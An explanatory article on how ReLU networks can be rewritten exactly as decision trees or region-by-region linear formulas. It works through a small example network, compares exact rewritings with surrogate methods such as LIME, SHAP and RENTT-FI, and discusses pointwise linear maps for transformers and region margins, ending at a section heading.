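# Rewriting ReLU Networks as Decision Trees and Region-by-Region Linear Models

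## What a ReLU network computes and what it can be rewritten as

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, whose numerical weights are learned from examples. In a ReLU network, the neurons apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Because ReLU has two linear pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Anyone who has the weights can therefore rewrite the same function as a list of regions and their formulas, or as a decision tree that routes each input to its formula.

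People want to do this because networks are hard to read directly. A person can inspect all of a network's weights, but they rarely show why one input received a high score and another a low one. A person can follow a linear formula or a decision tree by hand, at least while it stays small. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, also limit this claim to small trees. They add that a tree that matches a network exactly has to combine several features in each test, which makes it hard to interpret directly.

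### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is its pre-activation, z, and its output is ReLU(z). The neuron is on for a given input if z is positive, and off otherwise. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer. If h is the list of outputs from one layer, the next layer computes Wh + b, with one row of weights in W and one bias in b for each of its neurons, and applies ReLU to every entry. The first layer takes the input features. The last layer usually omits ReLU and returns a score, or one score per class. An expression of the form Wx + b, a linear formula plus a constant, is an affine map, although much of the literature calls it "linear".

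The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. A region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Inside a region the network is affine, or, as Lee and Jaakkola (2019) put it in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, it "degenerates to a linear model". The first layer's pre-activations are affine in the input x. Each is then multiplied by 1 if its neuron is on and by 0 if it is off, so with the pattern fixed, the layer's outputs are also affine in x. The second layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which are again affine, and the same step repeats up to the final score.

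The same argument shows that each region is a convex polytope, meaning that it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every pre-activation is affine within the region, so the condition that a neuron is on, or off, is one linear inequality in x, satisfied by the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, of which ReLU is the simplest common case.

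We need a convention for whether a neuron is on or off when its pre-activation is exactly zero. Lee and Jaakkola count it as on and note that the choice is arbitrary. Counting it as off gives the same output, because ReLU(0) = 0.

### A worked network

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill the unit square. It has two neurons in its first layer, one in its second, and a single score y:

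- z1 = x1 − x2
- z2 = x1 + x2 − 1
- z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 0.5
- y = 1 − 2·ReLU(z3)

The class is "high" if y is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise.

For the input (0.9, 0.4), z1 is 0.5 and z2 is 0.3. Both are positive, so z3 is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is also positive. The score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the class is low. When all three neurons are on, each ReLU returns its input unchanged, so z3 becomes (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 = 2x1 − 1.5, and y becomes 4 − 4x1, which again gives 0.4 at x1 = 0.9. Because x2 cancels out, small changes in it don't change the score, although x2 still helps determine whether an input lies in this region.

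Three neurons allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Seven of them occur:

| z1 | z2 | z3 | Where in the unit square | Score y | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 | 4/16 |
| on | off | off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 3/16 |
| off | on | off | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 | 1 | 3/16 |
| on | on | off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ 0.75 | 1 | 1/16 |
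| on | off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 > 0.5 | 2 − 2x1 + 2x2 | 1/16 |
| off | on | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1.5 | 4 − 2x1 − 2x2 | 1/16 |
| on | on | on | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > 0.75 | 4 − 4x1 | 3/16 |

The missing pattern has z1 and z2 off and z3 on. No input can produce it, because z3 equals −0.5 when both first-layer neurons are off. Chu and colleagues point to the same effect in larger networks, where many conceivable patterns never arise because a neuron's state depends heavily on the states of neurons in earlier layers. The number of patterns that do arise may still grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

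In the square, z1 and z2 change state along the two diagonals. The boundary of z3 is a bent line that starts at (0.5, 0), runs diagonally to (0.75, 0.25), goes straight up to (0.75, 0.75) and turns back to (0.5, 1). Both corners lie on the diagonals, where z2 or z1 switches. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, in general, first-layer neurons cut the input space along flat hyperplanes and a later neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier one.

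The four regions with z3 off share the formula y = 1 and together form a single hexagon. They count as four regions or one depending on the definition of "linear region". *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives two definitions, the set of inputs with the same activation pattern or a maximal connected set on which the function is linear. The worked network has seven regions by the first definition and four by the second. Hanin and Rolnick use the second, and warn that such regions need not be convex, although regions defined by activation pattern always are. They also show that for typical weights most neighbouring patterns have different formulas, and note that regions can merge when an entire layer is off. In the worked network z3 is the only neuron in its layer, which is why so much of the square has the same formula. Merging will not reduce the number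 of regions this much in general.

### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, starting at the root. Each test sends the input down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Trees differ in the tests they allow and in what their leaves contain.

An axis-aligned test compares one feature with a threshold, as in x1 > 0.75, while an oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features, as in x1 − x2 > 0.5. As Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994) describe in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, axis-aligned tests cut the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, while oblique tests cut it into polytopes of any orientation. If the true boundary is slanted, an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with a staircase, but an oblique tree can capture it with one test. Murthy and colleagues caution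 that an oblique tree with fewer leaves is not always simpler, since each test lists several coefficients and the tree may therefore contain more information in total.

The condition for a neuron to be on is an oblique test, which is why a network can be translated into a tree. An axis-aligned tree can't exactly reproduce the worked network's score, because the score's formula changes across several slanted borders between regions, and no finite set of boxes can reproduce a slanted line.

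Each leaf of an ordinary tree holds a constant, either a class or a number, while each leaf of a model tree holds its own formula, often a linear one. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) describes these formulas as replacing the average of the training responses that a standard tree stores. A tree with constant leaves can reproduce the class that the network in the worked example assigns but not its score, y, because y slopes across three of the regions and a finite tree with constant leaves produces only steps.

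The difference between matching a score and matching a class also matters when a network has to imitate a tree. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, unlimited width and a bound on the size of the weights. Such a network cannot equal the function that is 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, which is what an axis-aligned tree computes. But Kumar constructs a smooth score within the bound that, when thresholded, picks out exactly the same box. Anyone who claims that a tree and a network are equivalent therefore needs to specify whether they agree on the score or only on the class.

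### Exact rewritings and surrogates

An exact rewriting is a tree or a set of linear models that gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. It is derived algebraically from the network's weights. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network with some error, usually because it was trained on the network's outputs for many inputs.

Chu and colleagues object to surrogates because nothing guarantees that a simple model can imitate a complicated network, so an explanation drawn from the imitation may not describe the network. Craven and Shavlik (1996) make the case for surrogates in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box that answers queries, so it works for any architecture, and it lets the user limit the tree's size in advance. With at most 15 tests per tree, the trees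 agreed with their networks on between 85.7 and 95.9 per cent of test examples across four data sets. Fitting a surrogate therefore lets the user control its size but means accepting some disagreement, whereas an exact rewriting agrees fully with the network but has a size that the user can't choose.

Whether a decision tree or a set of region-by-region linear models is preferable depends on what somebody wants to know, and a ReLU network can be rewritten in more ways than these two.

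A person who needs to explain one decision needs only the formula for that input. For (0.9, 0.4), the formula is y = 4 − 4x1, which is exact throughout the region around that input but isn't guaranteed to hold outside it. OpenBox, a method by Chu and colleagues, computes such formulas in closed form.

The full list of regions, like the table above, gives the network's exact score for every input. An auditor can use it to survey the network's behaviour, for instance to find every region where the score falls as x1 rises. A list of only the regions reached by some data set is also exact within those regions, but it doesn't cover the rest of the input space.

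An exact tree contains the same formulas, plus an ordered series of tests that leads each input to the right one. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) builds this tree by testing the neurons one after another. Such a tree can replace the network, and it shows the tests that led to each answer. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea to controllers, which are networks that choose the action with the highest score. In that case, the tree must choose the same action as the network on every input.

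A small approximate tree gives an overview that fits on a page. For the worked network, a single test is enough. It classifies an input as low if x1 ≥ 0.875 and high otherwise. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, this tree agrees with the network's class on 63/64 of them, about 98.4 per cent. It is wrong in two small triangles next to the bottom and top edges, where the network's class is low although x1 is below 0.875. It also leaves out the score and doesn't show that x2 matters.

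Rules are separate if-then statements, and they need not cover every input. For example, the rule "If x1 ≥ 0.875, then low" always holds for the worked network but applies to only an eighth of the square. Such a rule helps someone who wants a guarantee about certain inputs and doesn't need an explanation of the others. Other rules are approximate and need the same scrutiny as a surrogate tree.

A network with smooth activation functions cannot be rewritten exactly as a finite tree. The title of Aytekin's paper obscures this limit, and its abstract extends the equivalence to any activation function. But the paper explains that a smooth function counts as having infinitely many linear pieces, so even one neuron would need infinitely many branches. Monke and colleagues replace smooth functions with piecewise linear approximations, which gives up exactness. A smooth function at the end of a classifier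 is less of a problem. The logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, exceeds 0.5 exactly when the score is above zero, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses this fact to read the class directly from the score at the leaf.

### Origins

Early work converted decision trees into networks. Brent (1991), in *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets*, found back-propagation, the usual training method, too slow, and instead grew an oblique decision tree and translated it into a network of on-off units, with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. Brent did not regard the idea as new, and Lee and Jaakkola list similar constructions by Sethi in 1990 and by Cios and Liu in 1992. Other researchers wanted to extract readable rules from existing networks. Craven and Shavlik cite attempts from 1988 onwards,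 and Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, derived if-then rules from trained networks. By the end of 1995 the field was large enough for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to publish *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Exact conversion of ReLU networks took shape from about 2018, when Chu and colleagues turned a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers. Monke and colleagues credit Nguyen and co-workers with an exact conversion to trees in 2020. Aytekin published a version in 2022 and acknowledged that it overlapped with earlier work on feedforward ReLU networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proved that every such network equals a tree with oblique tests and linear models at its leaves. In 2025 Monke and colleagues extended the theory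 to convolutional and recurrent networks and published RENTT, an algorithm meant to make the conversion practical in time and memory.

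## Computing the exact linear formula for one input

OpenBox, the method by Chu and colleagues, finds the formula for a single input by running the network and recording the activation pattern. It then replaces each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0 and multiplies the weight matrices together while collecting the biases.

### Deriving the formula

Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and biases of layer k. Let Dₖ be a square matrix with the states of the layer's neurons on its diagonal, 1 for on and 0 for off, and zeros everywhere else. For every input with this pattern, multiplying by Dₖ does the same as applying ReLU. If the pre-activations of layer k are Aₖx + cₖ, its outputs are therefore Dₖ(Aₖx + cₖ). The next layer multiplies these by its own weights and adds its own biases, which gives a recursion:

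- A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁
- Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ
- cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁

At the last layer, A holds the coefficients of the score and c holds its constant. Written out for a network with two hidden layers (the layers that come before the output), the score is:

y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) uses the same diagonal matrices. Chu and colleagues allow any slope and intercept for each piece of the activation function, so their version also covers variants of ReLU that shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero.

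For the input (0.9, 0.11), the worked network has pre-activations z1 = 0.79, z2 = 0.01 and z3 = 0.3, so all three neurons are on and the diagonal matrices are identity matrices. W₁ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b₁ = (0, −1). With W₂ = (1, 1) and b₂ = −0.5, the recursion gives A₂ = (2, 0) and c₂ = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The output layer multiplies by −2 and adds 1, so the coefficients become (−4, 0) and the constant becomes 3 + 1 = 4. The resulting formula, y = 4 − 4x1, gives 0.4 at this input, which matches the network's output.

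Standard software for training networks can find the same coefficients, because inside a region they are the gradient of the score, the rate at which it changes with each feature. The constant is the score minus the coefficients times the input, here 0.4 − (−3.6) = 4. If every bias is zero, the constant is also zero and the output equals the gradient times the input, a property that Arcadia Science (2025) describes for simple ReLU networks.

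A classifier with several classes has one such formula per class. The network usually ends in a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities and is not linear. The exact formulas therefore describe the scores before softmax. These scores are enough to determine the class, as is the score before a logistic function.

### The region and the cost

The recursion also gives the boundaries of the region, because each row of Aₖx + cₖ is one neuron's pre-activation as a function of the input. The region containing (0.9, 0.11) is defined by x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and 2x1 − 1.5 > 0. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per hidden neuron, because a piece of an activation function can have both a lower and an upper end. Each piece of ReLU has only one end, at zero, so a ReLU network with N hidden neurons needs N inequalities.

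Chu and colleagues use the coefficients in these inequalities to explain why an input belongs to its region, which is a different question from why it gets its score.

Some inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. For instance, where z1 and z3 are on and z2 is off, the condition x1 − x2 > 0.5 makes x1 − x2 > 0 unnecessary. OpenBox removes such inequalities with a 1989 method by Caron and co-workers. A linear program can also test whether an inequality is redundant by checking whether any input breaks it while satisfying all the others. In the region around (0.9, 0.11), all three inequalities are necessary.

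Finding the pattern and building the formula both take little computation. Finding the pattern takes one multiplication for each weight in the hidden layers. Building the formula takes d + 1 multiplications for each weight after the first layer, where d is the number of features, because each of these weights multiplies d coefficients and a constant. The network in the worked example needs 6 multiplications for the pattern and 9 for the formula. For a fixed network, the total grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of features. OpenBox can therefore process a whole training set, storing each region the first time an input falls in it, and add more regions later as new inputs fall in them.

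### Exact formulas compared with fitted ones

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks. One had 22 hidden neurons and separated two classes among 20,000 points in the plane. Those points produced 266 of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) conceivable patterns. Two others had 10 hidden neurons each and classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 8,000 training images per network. The images produced 78 of 1,024 conceivable patterns in the network that distinguished ankle boots from bags, and 23 in the one that distinguished coats from pullovers. These counts include only regions that contain training inputs, so a network may have more formulas than were counted.

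Chu and colleagues mainly compared OpenBox with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which doesn't use the network's weights. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. It was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so the researchers sampled 600 for each pair of classes. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities on every image. LIME came fairly close on boots and bags but was far off on coats and pullovers, which were harder to tell apart, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's perfect match follows from the algebra and only confirms that the code works, so LIME's large errors on the harder pair are more informative.

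Chu and colleagues also compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical coefficients for about half the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. LIME's coefficients were much less similar, since it fits a new model to every image. For the other half, OpenBox's formula changed between the two, so an exact formula can still be an unstable explanation.

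In a third test, which OpenBox could have failed, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. On both pairs, zeroing the pixels OpenBox chose changed the predicted probability more and flipped more labels than zeroing the same number chosen by LIME. Zeroing pixels can move an image out of its region, and the formula need not hold outside it, so this result is some evidence that the coefficients are useful slightly beyond the region. OpenBox's advantage was larger on boots and bags, where the network's probabilities were nearly all 0 or 1, which left LIME with little variation to fit.

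An exact formula with 784 coefficients, one per pixel, can still be hard to read. Chu and colleagues found the coefficients for coats and pullovers cluttered, so they trained new networks whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. The coefficients then highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8 to 86.7 per cent. The number of patterns fell from 266 to 41 on the points in the plane, from 78 to 3 on boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 on coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues say the new coefficients are easier to understand, but they base this on their own reading of the pictures.

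In the constrained coats-and-pullovers network, one region contains 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its formula classifies 89.4 per cent of them correctly. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, reached at most 78.2 per cent under the same constraints and 84.7 per cent without them. Even if the region's formula misclassified all 126 remaining images, it would be right on about 88 per cent of the training set, so a better linear classifier existed than the one logistic regression found. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets a few awkward images aside so that a linear formula can separate the rest, but 126 images are too few to account for the difference.

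### Regions with few data points

Sudjianto and colleagues found that larger networks can leave very few records in each region. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons each on credit records from FICO. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, so almost every record had its own linear formula.

They treat a region as unreliable if it contains a single training input or inputs of only one class. Such regions made up 98.2 per cent of the total on the credit data, 84.9 per cent on points arranged in two noisy circles, and 52.9 per cent on Boston house prices. The formula in such a region is still exactly what the network computes, but its coefficients can't be checked against the data inside the region. It can therefore be used to explain why the network gave a score, but not to learn how credit risk depends on income or debt.

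The Aletheia toolkit tests each region's formula on the training inputs in that region and on the whole training set. For classifiers it uses the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the circles data, the largest region's formula scored 0.74 inside the region and 0.50 overall, as expected when the boundary changes direction from place to place. On the credit data, the formulas of several large regions had similar coefficients and did better on the whole training set than in their own regions, so one formula might have been enough.

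Sudjianto and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to merge regions that lie close together and whose linear formulas have similar coefficients and constants. They merge groups with too few training inputs, for example 30 or fewer, into a larger neighbour, then fit a new linear or logistic model to each final group's training data. The resulting model is no longer an exact rewriting of the network, and it still depends on the original network to assign each input to a region.

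Flattening removes that dependence by building a network with a single hidden layer and one neuron per merged group. It starts the neurons from the groups' formulas, then trains the network further. The table below gives average test results over 100 runs. The last column gives results for a network of the same size as the flattened one but with random starting weights.

| Data set and measure | Groups after merging | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Random start |
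|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave (error, lower is better) | 10.3 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.335 |
| Two circles (AUC, higher is better) | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.828 |
| Boston house prices (error) | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 |
| FICO credit records (AUC) | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.755 |

On the credit data, merging often left a single logistic regression without hurting performance. The merged model did slightly better than the network, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Sudjianto and colleagues also describe the merged models as close to the originals on the other data sets. That is reasonable for house prices but generous for the wave, where the error rose by about half.

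Sudjianto and colleagues then applied the method to home loans. A regulated lender has to show that its model's variables act in the expected direction, for example that a lower credit score raises the chance of default. From a million loans, the researchers drew a sample with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults and trained a network with two layers of five neurons. The network had 62 regions, of which 14 contained only one loan or only loans with the same outcome. Merging the regions into three groups raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value mattered most. In a group where 90 per cent of borrowers defaulted, the most important variable was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

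Sudjianto and colleagues also attach p-values and confidence intervals to the merged models. The standard formulas assume that the groups were chosen without looking at the data. Here the groups come from a network and a clustering fitted to the same training data, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Feature effects, contributions and importance

Users who have a formula often ask which feature mattered most. Monke and colleagues distinguish a feature's effect, which is its coefficient in the region's formula, from its contribution, which is that coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. At (0.9, 0.11), the effects are −4 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the contributions are −3.6 and 0. Adding the contributions to the formula's constant, 4, gives the score, 0.4. Both measures are 0 for x2, although lowering x2 by just over 0.01 would move the input into a region with a different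 formula.

RENTT-FI, the feature-importance part of RENTT, reads these coefficients from the leaves of its decision tree, but the closed form gives the same ones without a tree. RENTT-FI also averages them within regions and across regions. Monke and colleagues call the results "ground truth" and use them to judge other methods, including LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the network's average output and divides the difference between that average and the output for the given input among the features. It reveals the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders. BreakDown also starts from the average output but uses a single order.

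The first tests used functions with known answers. For a network trained on |x|, RENTT-FI correctly gave an effect of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. SHAP and BreakDown produced the same curve shifted by a constant of 0.5, while LIME produced plateaus or a smooth S-shaped curve, depending on its settings. For the linear function y = 4a + b + 0.001c, RENTT-FI recovered the effect of 4 for a. SHAP and BreakDown again differed from RENTT-FI mainly by a constant.

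On real data the gaps were much larger. Monke and colleagues measured these gaps by dividing the typical difference between two methods by the average size of their values. For tasks that predict a number, RENTT-FI differed from the other three methods by 153 to 549 per cent. For classification it differed from them by 1,696 to 10,379 per cent, while the other methods differed from one another by 44 to 496 per cent. Monke and colleagues conclude that the established methods fail to capture the true importance of features.

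Much of this gap may come from the methods' different starting points. In the worked network, RENTT-FI starts from 4, the formula's value at x1 = 0, which is far outside the formula's region. SHAP starts from the average score, which is about 0.854 if inputs are spread evenly over the square. SHAP assigns −0.455 to x1 and 0.001 to x2, while RENTT-FI assigns −3.6 and 0. With the starting points included, both sets of numbers add up to 0.4, and both methods make x1 responsible for nearly all of the change. Monke and colleagues deliberately left these differences in their comparison because they consider the intercept part of each explanation. In the |x| test, the intercept explains all of the disagreement with SHAP and BreakDown, but the percentages for real data don't separate the intercept's effect from any real error.

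RENTT-FI's contributions also depend on where a feature's scale begins. Measuring x1 from 0.5 instead of 0 changes the formula to y = 2 − 4x1 and the contribution from −3.6 to −1.6, although the network behaves the same way. The effect stays at −4, which makes it a much better candidate for ground truth.

The even larger gaps in classification may partly come from a difference in units. RENTT-FI's contributions add up to the score before the final softmax or logistic function, which can be any size. If the other methods explained the probabilities, as such tools usually do, their values would be on a smaller scale.

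Monke and colleagues also compared RENTT-FI with two methods that rate features over a whole data set, Shapley Effects and SAGE. All three ranked the features of the linear function in the same order, but Monke and colleagues object that Shapley Effects and SAGE underestimate the features and give a disproportionate share to a. However, Shapley Effects divide up the variance of the output, and variance grows with the square of a coefficient. If a and b vary independently and equally, their Shapley Effects should be in the ratio 16 to 1. The reported values, 0.057 and 0.0034, are in the ratio of about 17 to 1, so they are roughly correct as shares of variance, though RENTT-FI measures something else. The methods disagreed about the ranking on California house prices, car evaluations and forest cover.

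RENTT-FI's averages also depend on how regions are weighted. They give every region the same weight, however many inputs it contains. For the worked network, the average effect of x1 over the seven regions is −8/7, or about −1.14. Weighting regions by area gives −1, and counting the four flat regions as one gives −2. The average effect of x2 is zero because its coefficients of 2 and −2 cancel. Sudjianto and colleagues instead square the coefficients and weight them by the number of training inputs in each region. With evenly spread inputs, this gives x2 an eighth of the two features' combined importance.

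In another test, Monke and colleagues applied each method to a network and to the equivalent tree. BreakDown's values for the two models usually differed by less than 5 per cent when the task was to predict a number, but by more than 200 per cent on three of the classification data sets. A method that only queries a model cannot distinguish two models that give identical outputs, so differences this large must come from random sampling or from the way the experiment presented the two models. Monke and colleagues instead interpret them as a failing of the methods.

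Monke and colleagues concede that importance can be interpreted in several ways and that their comparison may favour their own interpretation. RENTT-FI gives the exact coefficients and, once the tree exists, runs hundreds to thousands of times faster than LIME, SHAP or BreakDown. Those three methods measure something else, so the fact that their results differ from RENTT-FI's doesn't show that they are wrong about importance.

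### Linear maps for transformers at a single input

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, generally have no regions with a fixed linear formula, because their attention layers combine information from different words using weights that depend on the input, their normalisation layers divide by the size of the signal, and their activation functions are usually smooth. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still obtains a linear map for one input by freezing the attention weights, the divisors and the activation functions' gates at their values for that input.

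The activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) illustrates the method. Its gate, the sigmoid, lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.881 at x = 2. Freezing the gate at this value gives the linear map 0.881x, which agrees with Swish at x = 2. At x = 1 the frozen map gives 0.881, but Swish gives 0.731. The slopes differ even at x = 2, where the frozen map's is 0.881 and Swish's is 1.091. In a ReLU network the gates are 0 or 1 and stay constant throughout a region, so the frozen coefficients are also the gradient. In a transformer the frozen coefficients are not the gradient, so the frozen map doesn't predict how the output responds to even a tiny change in the input.

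The revised version of Golden's paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, accordingly calls the maps "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear. It covers Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the maps match the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets its own matrix, and every new input needs new matrices. Computing them for an input of eight tokens took about 10 seconds on a model with 3 billion parameters. Golden accepts that the matrices would be very different for nearby input vectors, but argues that this matters less for language models, which only receive the vectors of actual tokens.

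Matching the output at one input is a weak requirement, since infinitely many matrices turn a given vector into a given output. The frozen matrices are better justified than the others because they follow the network's own computation, and Golden offers some evidence that they are meaningful. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominate the matrices, and they correspond to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "most", which was one model's next word. Golden also took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and inserted its effect into Qwen 3 8B, which then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents three such examples as pilot results.

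*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block* (2026) looks for a single linear map that works for many inputs. It records the inputs and outputs of one feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, over a large body of text and fits a linear layer to them by least squares. The fitted layer has an eighth of the block's parameters and can replace some blocks with almost no loss. Unlike Golden's maps, it applies to new text, but it is an approximation whose error depends on the block.

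## Checking whether a linear explanation holds for nearby inputs

Two almost identical inputs can have very different exact formulas. At (0.9, 0.11), the example network's score is 0.40 and its coefficients are (−4, 0). At (0.9, 0.09), the score is 0.38 and the coefficients are (−2, 2), because z2 is now off. So x2 has no effect in the first formula but as large an effect as x1 in the second.

The score changes continuously across the boundary because a neuron's output reaches zero just as the neuron switches off. The two formulas therefore agree on the boundary, and both give 0.40 at (0.9, 0.1). But the neuron's slope jumps from 1 to 0 there, and the network's coefficients change with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a ReLU network's prediction as piecewise linear and its attribution, the list of feature importances, as piecewise constant.

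### The region margin

The region margin is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region. Each pre-activation z is affine inside the region, so z reaches zero at a distance of |z| divided by the length of its gradient. The margin is the smallest of these distances over all neurons:

margin(x) = min |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖

At (0.9, 0.11), the three neurons give:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Gradient | Length of gradient | Distance |
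|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.79 | (1, −1) | √2 | 0.56 |
| z2 | 0.01 | (1, 1) | √2 | 0.007 |
| z3 | 0.30 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.15 |

The margin is therefore 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, which is the distance to the boundary of z2. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that the formula holds for every input within this distance. The calculation treats the boundary of z3 as straight, although it bends. This causes no error, because the boundary can bend only where another neuron switches, and that neuron's boundary is then nearer.

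The margin is the distance the formula holds in the worst direction, and it may hold much further in others. From (0.9, 0.11), for example, raising x2 doesn't change the formula until x2 reaches 0.9. One extra run of the network is enough to check a direction. If a point further along has the same activation pattern, the formula holds everywhere in between, because regions are convex.

The margin can also understate how far a formula holds, because neighbouring regions sometimes have the same formula. At (0.5, 0.49) the margin is again about 0.007, since z1 and z2 both switch nearby, but y = 1 holds for every input within 0.25.

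Computing the margin requires the gradient of every neuron, not just the score. Lee and colleagues freeze the neurons' on-off states, which makes the network linear. They then run one test vector per feature and one vector of zeros through it, and subtract the zero vector's results from the others to get all the gradients at once. The margin depends on the features' units, so it means little unless the features are on comparable scales.

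### Why large networks have small margins

The margin is a minimum over all neurons, so it tends to shrink as a network grows. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that with random initial weights, the average margin is at least a constant divided by n, the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the average margin at 10,000 random points stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, that range would be 0.002 to 0.008.

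Depth also affects how much the formula changes from one input to another. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, write the gradient as a sum over all paths through active neurons. They assume that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter are active for both inputs in a typical pair. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so the share of paths the two inputs have in common halves with every layer. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or less than 0.001 after ten.

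Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline to about 1/√L when the network also rescales its signals suitably. The analysis covers only networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training.

The formula may change little even when the margin is small. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) measured how far a network's output departed from a straight line along straight paths between images. They trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20 per cent noisy labels. As width increased, the number of regions along the paths kept rising, but the departure from a straight line rose and then fell. In the widest networks, many boundaries therefore separated similar formulas.

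Margins may also grow if training runs long enough. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) measure the density of boundaries around the data, which is high where neurons have steep gradients and pre-activations near zero. They cite and replicate experiments in which the number of regions near the data drops sharply late in training. Hanin and Rolnick stopped after 20 passes through the data, so the roughly constant margins they found may not hold in much longer runs.

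### Evidence that explanations are fragile

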